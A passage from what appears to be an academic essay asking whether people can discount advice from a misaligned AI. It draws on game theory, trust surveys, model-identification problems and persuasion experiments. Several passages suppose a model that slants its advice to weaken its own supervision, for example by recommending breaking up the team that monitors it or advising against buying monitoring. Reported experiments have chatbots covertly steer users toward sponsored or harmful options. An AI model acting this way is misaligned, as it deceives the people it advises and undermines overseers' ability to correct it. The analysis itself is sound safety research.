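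These critics are mostly answering the argument that superintelligent AI would bring catastrophe by default, but a listener needs only a weaker claim to doubt an AI's advice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. A system that only mildly wants more computing power could still slant its advice on the data-centre budget. The assumption that an AI's desires are random also matters, because real systems get their aims from training, and one trained to finish long tasks might well want to keep running. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument and calls for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

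So convergence may be a fair but unreliable guide to which topics are affected. Suppose that 80% of a system's misleading topics fall within the tenth that listeners suspect. If 1% of all topics are affected, the system misleads on 8% of suspect topics and 0.2% of the others. That difference is a good reason to check the suspect topics first, but it is not enough to make the manager reject a plan, because a verdict of "good" on a suspect topic would still be 93% reliable.

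A system could also pursue these ends without mentioning them. In Rushing's example, the politician's AI system made a false claim about a human adviser, not about its own powers. A system that wanted less supervision could recommend a reorganisation that would break up the team supervising it, or praise the job candidate least likely to ask questions. Levy and Razin's work gives a theoretical reason to expect this, because a sender with a large stake in one question will slant its answers to any other question that bears on it. Their listener understands the connection and discounts the advice, but a listener who missed it would take the advice at face value.

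A misaligned system that tried to weaken supervision indirectly, for example through its advice on an appointment, would have to predict the effects well, and a single appointment may do little. But if listeners revealed which subjects they distrusted its advice on, the system would have a reason to exert influence through its advice on other subjects. Listeners could distrust its advice on anything that might affect money, staffing or supervision, but in most organisations that would cover nearly everything they wanted advice about.

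## What a brand tells users about an AI's interests

Few users try to work out which topics an AI system might mislead them on. They know the product's name and perhaps something about the company behind it. From the name, they learn mostly about the company's interests. A misaligned model would also have interests of its own, which the company would not share and might not know about.

### The company's interests and the model's

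Suppose a traveller asks a branded assistant to recommend a hotel. The company may earn more if the traveller books with one of its partners, and a traveller who knows how the company makes money can guess this. A misaligned model may have no stake in hotels. If it wanted less supervision, it would instead slant its advice about monitoring, which could harm the company as much as the customer.

In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that people will mistake AI systems for friends when they are services, and that the corporations controlling them will exploit the confusion. His warning is about the companies, so a user who accepted it could still assume that the model did whatever the company wanted.

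A model's interests sometimes coincide with those of the company that sells it. If a company trains a model to please users because pleased users keep paying, the model may learn to flatter them, and someone who distrusted the company would be right to distrust the model too. But a model can also acquire aims in training that serve no company's commercial interests.

### A brand as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality beyond a bare minimum until they have bought the product, and managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. If a firm sells one customer something worse than it promised, every customer hears of it and stops buying its premium goods.

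Even that isn't enough to keep the firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a firm loses no profit when it loses future sales, and it does better to cheat once. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which gives the firm future profit to lose. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, describes the resulting brand value as a form of collateral. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

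Suppose a good product costs 8 to make and a poor one costs 5, the interest rate is 5% per period, and the firm sells the same quantity either way. If customers always find out after one period that a product is poor, a premium of 0.15 above cost keeps the firm honest. If they have only a 10% chance of finding out in each period, the premium has to be 1.50. At 1% it has to be 15, which nearly triples the price, and if customers never find out, no premium is high enough.

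A large AI company has a lot of future business to lose, so it has good reason to fix the faults its users notice. A well-known brand is therefore fair evidence that an assistant will handle everyday requests competently. It is much weaker evidence about concealed misalignment, because the risk of losing business protects users only if the company can see the defect and customers eventually can too.

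The firm in Klein and Leffler's analysis chooses the quality of its product, so it knows what it is selling. An AI developer does not choose to make a model misaligned and may be unable to tell whether it has. The threat of lost sales can still give the developer a reason to look harder for misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, that a round of testing would find the fault half the time, and that a scandal would cost the company $10 billion. The testing would be worth $500 million to the company if customers were sure to discover the fault eventually, but only $25 million if they had a 5% chance of discovering it. So when customers can't detect a fault, the company also has less reason to search for it.

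A company that finds a fault may be tempted to keep quiet, since the bond penalises it only for what customers learn. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can resist the temptation, at least before release. But the bond does not directly constrain the model, because a misaligned model loses nothing when its developer's sales fall, unless it wants people to keep using it.

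### What people expect an AI to choose

An economics experiment suggests what people assume about an AI's preferences when nobody has told them. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026, first circulated in 2025), He, Shorrer and Xia recruited 300 people in the United States online. Each participant made nine decisions with small sums at stake, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make when told to decide on behalf of a busy user. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 10 cents. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Participants did not know which model it was.

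| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction of the AI's choice | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperating with a stranger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guessing two thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

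In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 means the prediction matched the average person and 1 means it matched GPT-4o, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. For the bet in the table, participants expected GPT-4o to be slightly bolder than people, but it was far more cautious.

Participants' predictions also followed their own preferences. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give between 3.5 and 4.9 tokens more, depending on the sharing problem. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem they had not seen before, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what other humans would choose, these people relied on their own preferences to a similar extent, but their average predictions were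 much more accurate. Predicting from one's own preferences therefore seems to work tolerably well for other people's choices but badly for an AI's.

He and colleagues found that participants who used AI tools at least two days a week, or who paid for one, predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than other participants. They did not find that these frequent or paying users projected their own preferences onto the AI substantially less.

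He and colleagues then used a theoretical model to study how such mistakes would affect people who can hand decisions over to an AI. In the model, a person faces a problem without knowing its details. Acting on a guess brings an average loss, set to 1. Studying the problem removes that loss but takes effort, which counts as a loss of c. Handing the decision to the AI takes no effort, but the AI's choice differs from the best one by b, which causes a loss of b². The person notices only a fraction r of that gap, and so expects a loss of r²b².

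If r = 0.15, about the average score in the experiment, and b = 2, delegating lowers the person's payoff by 4, so they would do better to guess. But they expect delegating to lower it by only 0.09, and they delegate whenever studying the problem would lower it by more than that.

In this model, making an AI better aligned can leave its users worse off. If b is 7, even this person expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating and prefers to guess. If a new version reduces b to 6, the expected loss falls to 0.81, so the person delegates whenever studying would involve a greater loss, and actually loses 36 each time.

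Projecting one's own tastes onto the AI has a similar effect. Suppose the AI always chooses what suits the average person, and a user's tastes differ from the average by 1.5. If the user imagines that the AI shares 40% of this difference, the user expects to lose 0.81 by delegating, but would actually lose 2.25. Someone who makes the same assumption but differs from the average by 2 expects to lose 1.44, decides not to delegate and ends up better off. People with very unusual tastes are partly protected because the mismatch is too large for them to overlook.

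Participants could not delegate in the experiment, so over-delegation was predicted rather than observed. GPT-4o also wasn't trying to mislead them, and its choices differed from theirs in generosity and caution, not in any hidden purpose. With three other models of the time, a few predictions were already closer to the AI's choices than to people's, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto AI for longer, because this projection did not depend on what the AI chose.

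People start by assuming that an AI wants roughly what they want, which is worrying for the credibility argument. If the flood council perceived only 15% of its engineer's bias, it would treat a bias of 0.25 as about 0.04 and keep listening to an engineer whose advice it should ignore.

### Distrust of AI and trust in the assistant

Most Americans say in surveys that they distrust AI, which may seem to contradict this. But their answers depend heavily on whether the question is about AI in general, AI companies, or a particular assistant.

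Distrust of AI in general is high and has been growing. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 US adults in May 2026 and found that 36% did not trust AI at all, up from 27% the previous August, and another 27% trusted it only a little (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). In a poll that YouGov (2026) finished in April, 56% of US adult citizens had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, while 32% had at least a fair amount.

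Many people also distrust AI companies. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Even so, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that about half of adults now use chatbots, and that the share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year. In Britain, three in five people said they were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*).

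People are more trusting of the assistants themselves. For its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries and found that 55% trusted AI chatbots, while only about 34% trusted AI companies. The two figures are not quite comparable because, according to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents were asked whether chatbots would act in their best interests but whether companies would do what is right. Still, the chatbot question is close to a question about whether the sender is biased, and over half of the respondents trusted that the chatbot was on their side.

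Morning Consult's figures show a similar gap in trust between one product and its maker. In spring 2026, Americans who trusted ChatGPT outnumbered those who distrusted it by 18 percentage points, while the margin for OpenAI was 9 points.

Chatbot users trust chatbots more than non-users do. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), only 20% of people across the countries surveyed trusted news from chatbots, with 44% of chatbot users trusting it and 17% of everyone else. Trusting people may be more likely to take up chatbots, use may build trust, or both. Whatever the cause, a national average overstates how sceptical the people who use an AI are.

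### Advertising as an announced interest

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to American adults on its free plan and on Go, a paid plan. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that the ad program covered 89 countries and had over 100,000 advertisers, and that more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week.

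OpenAI promised from the start, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads would not influence the answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes Altman pledging that the company would not accept money to influence what ChatGPT tells people. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable ads, but this process runs separately from the system that writes the reply.

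Users therefore know that this interest concerns things they might buy and that it favours the advertisers. This gives them the information they need to discount a recommendation they know is sponsored, but it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

A brand can also back this particular promise fairly well. OpenAI designed the advertising system, so it is well placed to know whether payments affect the answers. Outsiders could ask ChatGPT the same questions on plans with and without ads and compare the replies, although they would need many comparisons to detect a slight slant. Ad revenue gives the company a motive to favour advertisers, but it also gives the company more to lose if users discovered the favouritism and left.

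OpenAI's ad policy reveals little about the model's own interests. A model that never favoured an advertiser could still give slanted advice about its own supervision, and keeping the ad system separate would not prevent that. OpenAI also states that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but a company can sincerely pursue that aim and still produce a model that misses it. Even a user who believed the whole policy would therefore learn little about whether the model was aligned. Clearly marked ads may also make everything outside them look disinterested.

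### Whether suspicion of the company is enough

A defender of the credibility argument could reply that people don't need to know about the model's interests if they already distrust the company. The manager who was less than 75% sure that a system was honest rejected its advice even with no evidence of misalignment, and suspicion of an AI company might push many users below a similar threshold. When a fault arises from the company's business, as flattery might, users would even be right to suspect the company.

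Most distrust of AI companies, though, is about things other than the AI's own interests. In Laughlin's survey, the most common complaints about the companies were that people have used their products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). About a third agreed that the companies collect and misuse personal data, and 31% that they put profit before the public good. Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilization. Someone with the more common worries would be wary of an assistant's shopping tips and its assurances about privacy, but would have no particular reason to doubt its advice on how to reorganise a department.

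Suspicion of the company can even make a misaligned model more persuasive. Suppose an AI company sells an extra monitoring service that is equally likely to be useful or useless to a particular customer, and the customer's manager asks the company's assistant whether to buy it. The manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant is honest and a 30% chance that it recommends whatever the company sells. If the assistant answers "don't buy", the manager concludes that the service is certainly useless, because an assistant that promotes the company's products would never advise against buying one.

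Suppose the true chances are 60% that the assistant is honest, 30% that it promotes the company's products and 10% that it is misaligned and wants less monitoring. A misaligned assistant always answers "don't buy". The manager would hear that answer 40% of the time, and one in eight of those answers would be wrong. The manager would still follow it with complete confidence, because the manager mistakenly considers only the company's interests.

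The discount also varies widely between countries. By Morning Consult's measure, people who trust ChatGPT outnumber those who distrust it by 80 percentage points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but by only 3 in Canada. Survey answers also don't show how people treat a particular piece of advice. American chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and kept rising after trust in the leading AI brands began to slip in late 2025. The two trends may be consistent, since someone who distrusts a system can sensibly use it for work that is easy to check.

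Many people have no view of the company behind an AI. Around three quarters of Americans are unfamiliar with brands such as Anthropic and xAI or have no opinion of them, according to Laughlin. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that, across six countries, 29% of people trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini, while fewer than 10% trusted most other brands, mainly because so few had heard of them. Users can't infer a company's interests from a name they don't recognize, and even a familiar name may be on a product that runs on another company's model.

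## Uncertainty about which system is speaking

People can discount a misaligned AI model's claims only when they know the claims come from that model, and often they can't tell. This problem remains even if the model's misalignment is common knowledge, as the credibility argument requires. For example, evaluators might establish that the model misleads its users, and the news might reach everyone, but people would still need to know when they were reading that model's output.

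### AI text under a human name

People may mistake M's words for a human author's. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,000 online newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Of 200 flagged articles the researchers checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI. In three leading national papers, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. The flagged opinion pieces included some published under the names of US senators and chief executives.

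Other kinds of writing show the same trend. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise since 2022 in undisclosed AI text in the British and Swedish parliaments. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that a tool from the detection company GPTZero flagged over 18% of the social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn.

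Much of this text is probably harmless. A senator who has an AI polish a column may agree with every word. But readers who think they are weighing the senator's judgement don't know that an AI may have chosen some of the arguments.

Most readers don't notice when text is AI-generated. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well people recognise AI-generated content. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. One of those came from a study with only 21 participants, in which people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people without that warning.

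AI text may be especially hard to recognise when it is true. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used older models, people recognised AI-written content as such 59% of the time when it was fake but only 45% of the time when it was truthful. A system that built trust with true statements before lying would benefit from this.

Live conversation does not make the task much easier. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had to say which was human. When GPT-4.5 played a persona, they picked it as the human in 73% of games. For *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built an AI system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the researcher and the imitation together. Thirteen identified the real one, too few to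 show that they did better than guessing.

Practice seems to help people recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. The best AI models are more accurate still. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only about one human text in 10,000. So a careful reader now has a good way to check whether an AI wrote something, but first needs a reason to do so.

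### When the name does not identify the model

People who know they are dealing with an AI may still be wrong about which one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They tested 24 connections at three such services by comparing the replies with the typical replies of many models, and 11 failed this identity check. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller free model.

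Some of the mismatches were less serious, as when a request for GPT-5-mini seemed to reach the full GPT-5. The method also made errors in a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew the true answers, wrongly failing 3% of genuine connections and passing 5% of substituted ones. But the differences could matter a great deal to users. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers.

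An official service can also change the model behind a name. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model flatter users, but the name stayed the same throughout. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one for each request, so a finding about one of them would have been hard to apply to a particular answer. Response times were also much more erratic at the shadow services than at the official ones. This could mean that the resellers were switching models, but retrying failed requests would produce a similar pattern.

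Even when the model stays the same, an operator (a company that runs a product built on it) can give it instructions that users do not see. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions. An evaluator who tested the model without those instructions could not have seen the behaviour.

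Someone who reads an AI's summary of a report knows that an AI wrote it, but may still treat each claim as the report's own. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 European Broadcasting Union study in which professional journalists assessed over 3,000 AI answers. Nearly half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major accuracy errors. Nothing suggests that these errors served any aim the AI had, but a reader who doesn't check the original would miss a deliberate distortion as easily as a mistake.

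### What an unsigned message is worth

Not knowing the source can make the manager from the earlier example too confident in a plan. Suppose the manager receives an unsigned assessment that a plan is good. There is an 80% chance that it came from an honest source and a 20% chance that it came from M, which calls every plan good. By the earlier formula, 1/(2 − h), the manager should be 83% sure that the plan is good. If the manager knew that M had written the assessment, it would carry no information, and the figure would stay at 50%.

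The manager only needs to be 80% sure to go ahead, and so adopts M's plan even though everyone knows that M is misaligned. With the same payoffs as before, a manager who follows unsigned assessments gains 0.1 per plan on average, while one who could identify and ignore M's assessments would gain 0.4.

If all the honest sources are human, the manager could try to judge whether an AI wrote the assessment. Suppose the manager's guesses are right 55% of the time, about as often as many readers' are. A manager who guesses that M wrote the assessment should still be 81% sure that the plan is good, and should still go ahead. With a detector as accurate as Gemini 4 Carbon, the manager's confidence would fall to 50% if the detector flagged the text and rise above 99% if it did not.

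If some of the honest sources are also AI systems, the manager has to know which AI wrote the text. In another test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for almost every text by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other developers. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. So if M were one version of a product and its replacement were honest, the text alone would not show which of them had written it. A manager who asks an AI to identify the author also has to trust that AI's answer.

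### Six reports from one source

People often check a doubtful source by looking for others that agree with it. In Rushing's example of the adviser accused of disloyalty, the reports and letters that seem to confirm the accusation have also passed through AI systems.

Suppose each source has an 80% chance of being honest, and a dishonest one would make the accusation whether or not it was true. A source will certainly report disloyalty if the adviser is disloyal, and has a 20% chance of reporting it if the adviser is loyal. Each independent report therefore multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 1/0.2 = 5, and six of them multiply the odds by 5⁶ = 15,625. But if six outlets are repeating one AI's claim, their reports together multiply the odds by only 5.

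The table shows how much this matters to a politician who at first thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal.

| Origin of the six reports | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the adviser is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent sources | 15,625 | 99.4% |
| 90% chance of six independent sources, 10% chance of one AI | 50 | 33% |
| One AI | 5 | 4.8% |

In the middle row, a 10% suspicion that the reports share an origin removes most of their value as evidence. More reports would hardly help, because the factor cannot exceed 50. The politician would learn more by tracing two of the reports to their origins than by collecting another twenty.

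Shared origins are common even without AI. Russell and colleagues mention that Advance Publications, which owns several widely read news sites, often runs the same article on more than one of them. An outlet would count as a separate source if it investigated the accusation itself, but not if it only reworded it. The origin is also harder to detect when a person has reworded the text. In one small test by Desai and colleagues, people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas. Fable 5.2 identified nearly all of the ideas as an AI's, but Gemini 4 Argon identified only 30%.

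### Talk through intermediaries

An AI that summarises documents or drafts briefings stands between a speaker and a listener. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) analyses chains of such intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the final decision. In equilibria where nobody randomises, an intermediary can never improve on direct communication, making one more biased can only reduce the set of possible outcomes, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

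The flood example shows why some biased intermediaries do no harm. Suppose the engineer, whose known bias is 0.1, can reach the council only through an AI assistant. The engineer reports "low" or "high", and the council spends 0.15 or 0.65. The assistant knows only which word the engineer used, so when the report is "low", it expects the right figure to be 0.15. If the assistant's own bias is 0.2, its preferred figure is then 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it passes on "low". If its bias is 0.3, its preferred figure is 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it reports "high" whatever the engineer told it. The assistant becomes unreliable once its bias exceeds 0.25.

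A council that knew the assistant's bias was 0.3 would ignore its message and spend 0.5. But a council that believed it was reading the engineer's own words would spend 0.65 every time. Its average loss would be 0.106, compared with 0.083 if it ignored the message and 0.031 if the assistant relayed the engineer's word faithfully. The council might also blame the engineer for the exaggeration.

Ambrus and colleagues found that none of these general results hold once people in the chain randomise, and an intermediary can then improve communication. The reason is related to a finding in *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007). The paper adds random errors to Crawford and Sobel's model, so that the listener sometimes receives a message the sender did not choose. For almost every level of bias, a small amount of this noise can leave both sides better off.

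For example, an engineer with a known bias of 0.3 normally can't tell the council anything. If the council took "low" literally, it would spend so little that the engineer would never say it. But if a bad telephone line turns one "high" in five into "low", and the council knows this, it spends 0.34 when it hears "low" and 0.58 when it hears "high". Because the council now spends more after hearing "low" than it would if it took the word literally, the engineer is willing to say it whenever the right figure is below about 0.16. The council's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070, and the engineer's falls from 0.173 to 0.160.

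An intermediary can have the same effect as the bad line. If it wants the council to spend about 0.12 less than is best, then on hearing "high" it would be indifferent between reporting "high" and "low", and so would be willing to change one "high" in five to "low".

This gives little reason to welcome confusion about which AI is speaking. The noise helped because it worked against the engineer's known leaning and the council knew how often it occurred. If the line had turned "low" into "high" instead, the engineer still could not have told the council anything. Noise also can't make M informative, because M wants every plan approved.

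### Blame that spreads from one system to others

Listeners who can't tell which system is speaking might still protect themselves by becoming warier of all AI systems after one misbehaves. There is good evidence that people do this. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments, each with about 700 Americans. Each participant read about an assistant who either deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure.

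In the second experiment, participants read about the assistant, Ezal, which was described as either an AI or a human. They rated how likely various agents were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the average rating for AIs in general from 2.5 to 3.6, about two fifths of the increase in Ezal's own rating. The average rating for humans in general stayed at around 4.1, almost unchanged, when Ezal was a human who misbehaved. So participants generalised more readily about AIs, but even after reading about a bad one, they thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally.

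The difference may depend on how broad the group is. In the first experiment, participants rated only chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, and blame spread about equally within each group. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. They also cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, which found that an AI's error damaged opinions of other AIs more than a person's error damaged opinions of other people. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

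Manoli and colleagues measured people's moral judgements about an invented assistant immediately after they read about it. The results don't show how long the suspicion lasts or whether it would stop anyone from following an AI's advice.

Wider suspicion is reasonable when a message might have come from M, or when other systems are likely to share M's fault. Models from one company may have had similar training, and models from different companies may also be related. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3 to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that Chinese developers had trained models on Claude's output. The tests measured only writing style, so they don't show whether a hidden aim would be passed on too, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between such models as independent confirmation.

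Suppose the manager uses a different system from M and knows which one it is. News of M's misconduct lowers the manager's trust in this system from 90% to 70%. That is below the 75% needed to justify following its advice, so the manager stops following it. If the two systems share a weakness and 70% is the right figure, the manager avoids an average loss of 0.1 per plan. If the fault was M's alone and 90% was right, the manager gives up an average gain of 0.3 per plan. Blaming other systems too readily also weakens a company's incentive to protect its reputation, because its honest models lose trust over a rival's faults.

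Wider suspicion also doesn't protect readers from AI text that they take for human writing. After M was exposed, readers might distrust every chatbot and still believe a newspaper column that M wrote under a person's name. If they asked an honest AI system to check the column, they would be less inclined to believe its answer.

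## Whether listeners who are told of the divergence discount what the AI says

Even if people know which system is speaking and that its interests differ from theirs, the credibility argument still depends on its third step, that they discount what the system tells them. In theory, a rational listener would. But the Paris students who knew that most senders wanted them to be wrong were still fooled by the fifth-round lie at first, so this step needs testing on real people, with an AI as the sender.

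### A chatbot with books to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. A randomly chosen fifth of the books they saw counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot that found five books at a time to match their request and ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

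| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

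Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

By chance, 20% of choices would have been sponsored books, so the models' sales talk had a large effect and the listing order had little. The models described sponsored books at length and with enthusiasm, but gave the other books flat descriptions or added caveats. The conversations in which they played down the other books most were especially likely to end with a sponsored choice.

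The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. If the chatbot's influence is measured as the share of sponsored choices above the 20% expected by chance, they reduced it by about 14%, with a margin of error running from a 37% cut to a 9% increase. The comparison is also imperfect because the unwarned group took part in January and the warned group in February. Over half of the people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

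Many of them may not have connected the label with the advice. Even with labels on the screen, detection accuracy reached only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored without asking what that meant for the chatbot's descriptions. A later step in the experiment supports this. Participants could swap their book for $1, and could change their minds after the researchers explained the set-up. The explanation reduced the share who kept their book by about five percentage points, as much among those who had seen the labels as among those who had not. The warned buyers therefore apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

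Hiding the sales talk made it less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, blunt persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, and subtle persuasion raised it by 14. To hide the persuasion, the models described the books more evenly. Sponsored books got 67 more words than the others in the blunt version and 29 more in the subtle one. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in wording account for over 90% of the gap in sponsored choices, though they did not vary the wording at random.

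That slightly favours the credibility argument, since a system that must avoid suspicion loses some influence even if nobody catches it. But the remaining influence can be substantial. The subtle chatbots still swayed about one buyer in seven, and fewer than one in ten participants could identify the books the chatbots were promoting.

### Whether following the advice was a mistake

The warned buyers who took a sponsored book may have reasoned soundly. The book was chosen at random from five that matched the request, so it was as likely as any of the others to be the one the buyer would enjoy most. A buyer who couldn't tell the five apart had no reason to avoid it. Even in a babbling equilibrium, where the sales talk changes nobody's beliefs, a buyer who likes five books equally may as well take the one the chatbot recommends.

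The sales talk harmed buyers only if it overrode what they knew about their own tastes, and the experiment gives little sign that it did. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the groups did not differ significantly. The stakes were also low, since about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. A real shop might well promote books that would not otherwise sell, and then the chatbot's advice would be worse than a random pick.

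Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested advice that was clearly against the user's interests. GPT-4o advised 233 people on imaginary purchases or on emotional problems such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one option that suited the user and three with serious faults, such as a subscription fee that would eventually exceed the user's budget. Some versions of the model had instructions to secretly steer people towards a particular bad option.

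In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent and 28% after talking to a neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral agent). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative agent a list of established psychological tactics did not raise these rates, but it may have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. Of the people advised on purchases by the agent with the list, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the manipulative agent without it.

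Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful, as one might expect if they assumed that an AI wants roughly what they want. But no group learned of the agent's aim beforehand, so the experiment measures the damage a hidden aim can do, not how much of it a warning would have prevented.

### Warnings before a political conversation

Several experiments on political persuasion included informed listeners. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model had instructions to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists while staying truthful. In the group that read no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

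A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed reduced the model's effect by 23%. A stronger version added the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive and a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party, and reduced the effect by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of participants who abandoned the misconception altogether fell from 34% to 22%.

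A third group read an undirected warning, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the last word. The warning made almost no difference, although the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17%.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined the transcripts and found that people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more than the unwarned group.

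Participants did discount what the model said, but not quite in the way the theory describes. The model was defending the expert consensus, so the warnings left more people believing something that most economists reject. The warnings still had an effect when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the misconception fitted the participant's party. A Republican who favoured rent control, for instance, heard a supposedly left-leaning chatbot argue against it. A listener correcting for a left-wing bias would find that argument more credible than usual, because it goes against the speaker's leaning. The participants seem to have trusted the speaker less in general instead of working out which of its claims the bias would affect.

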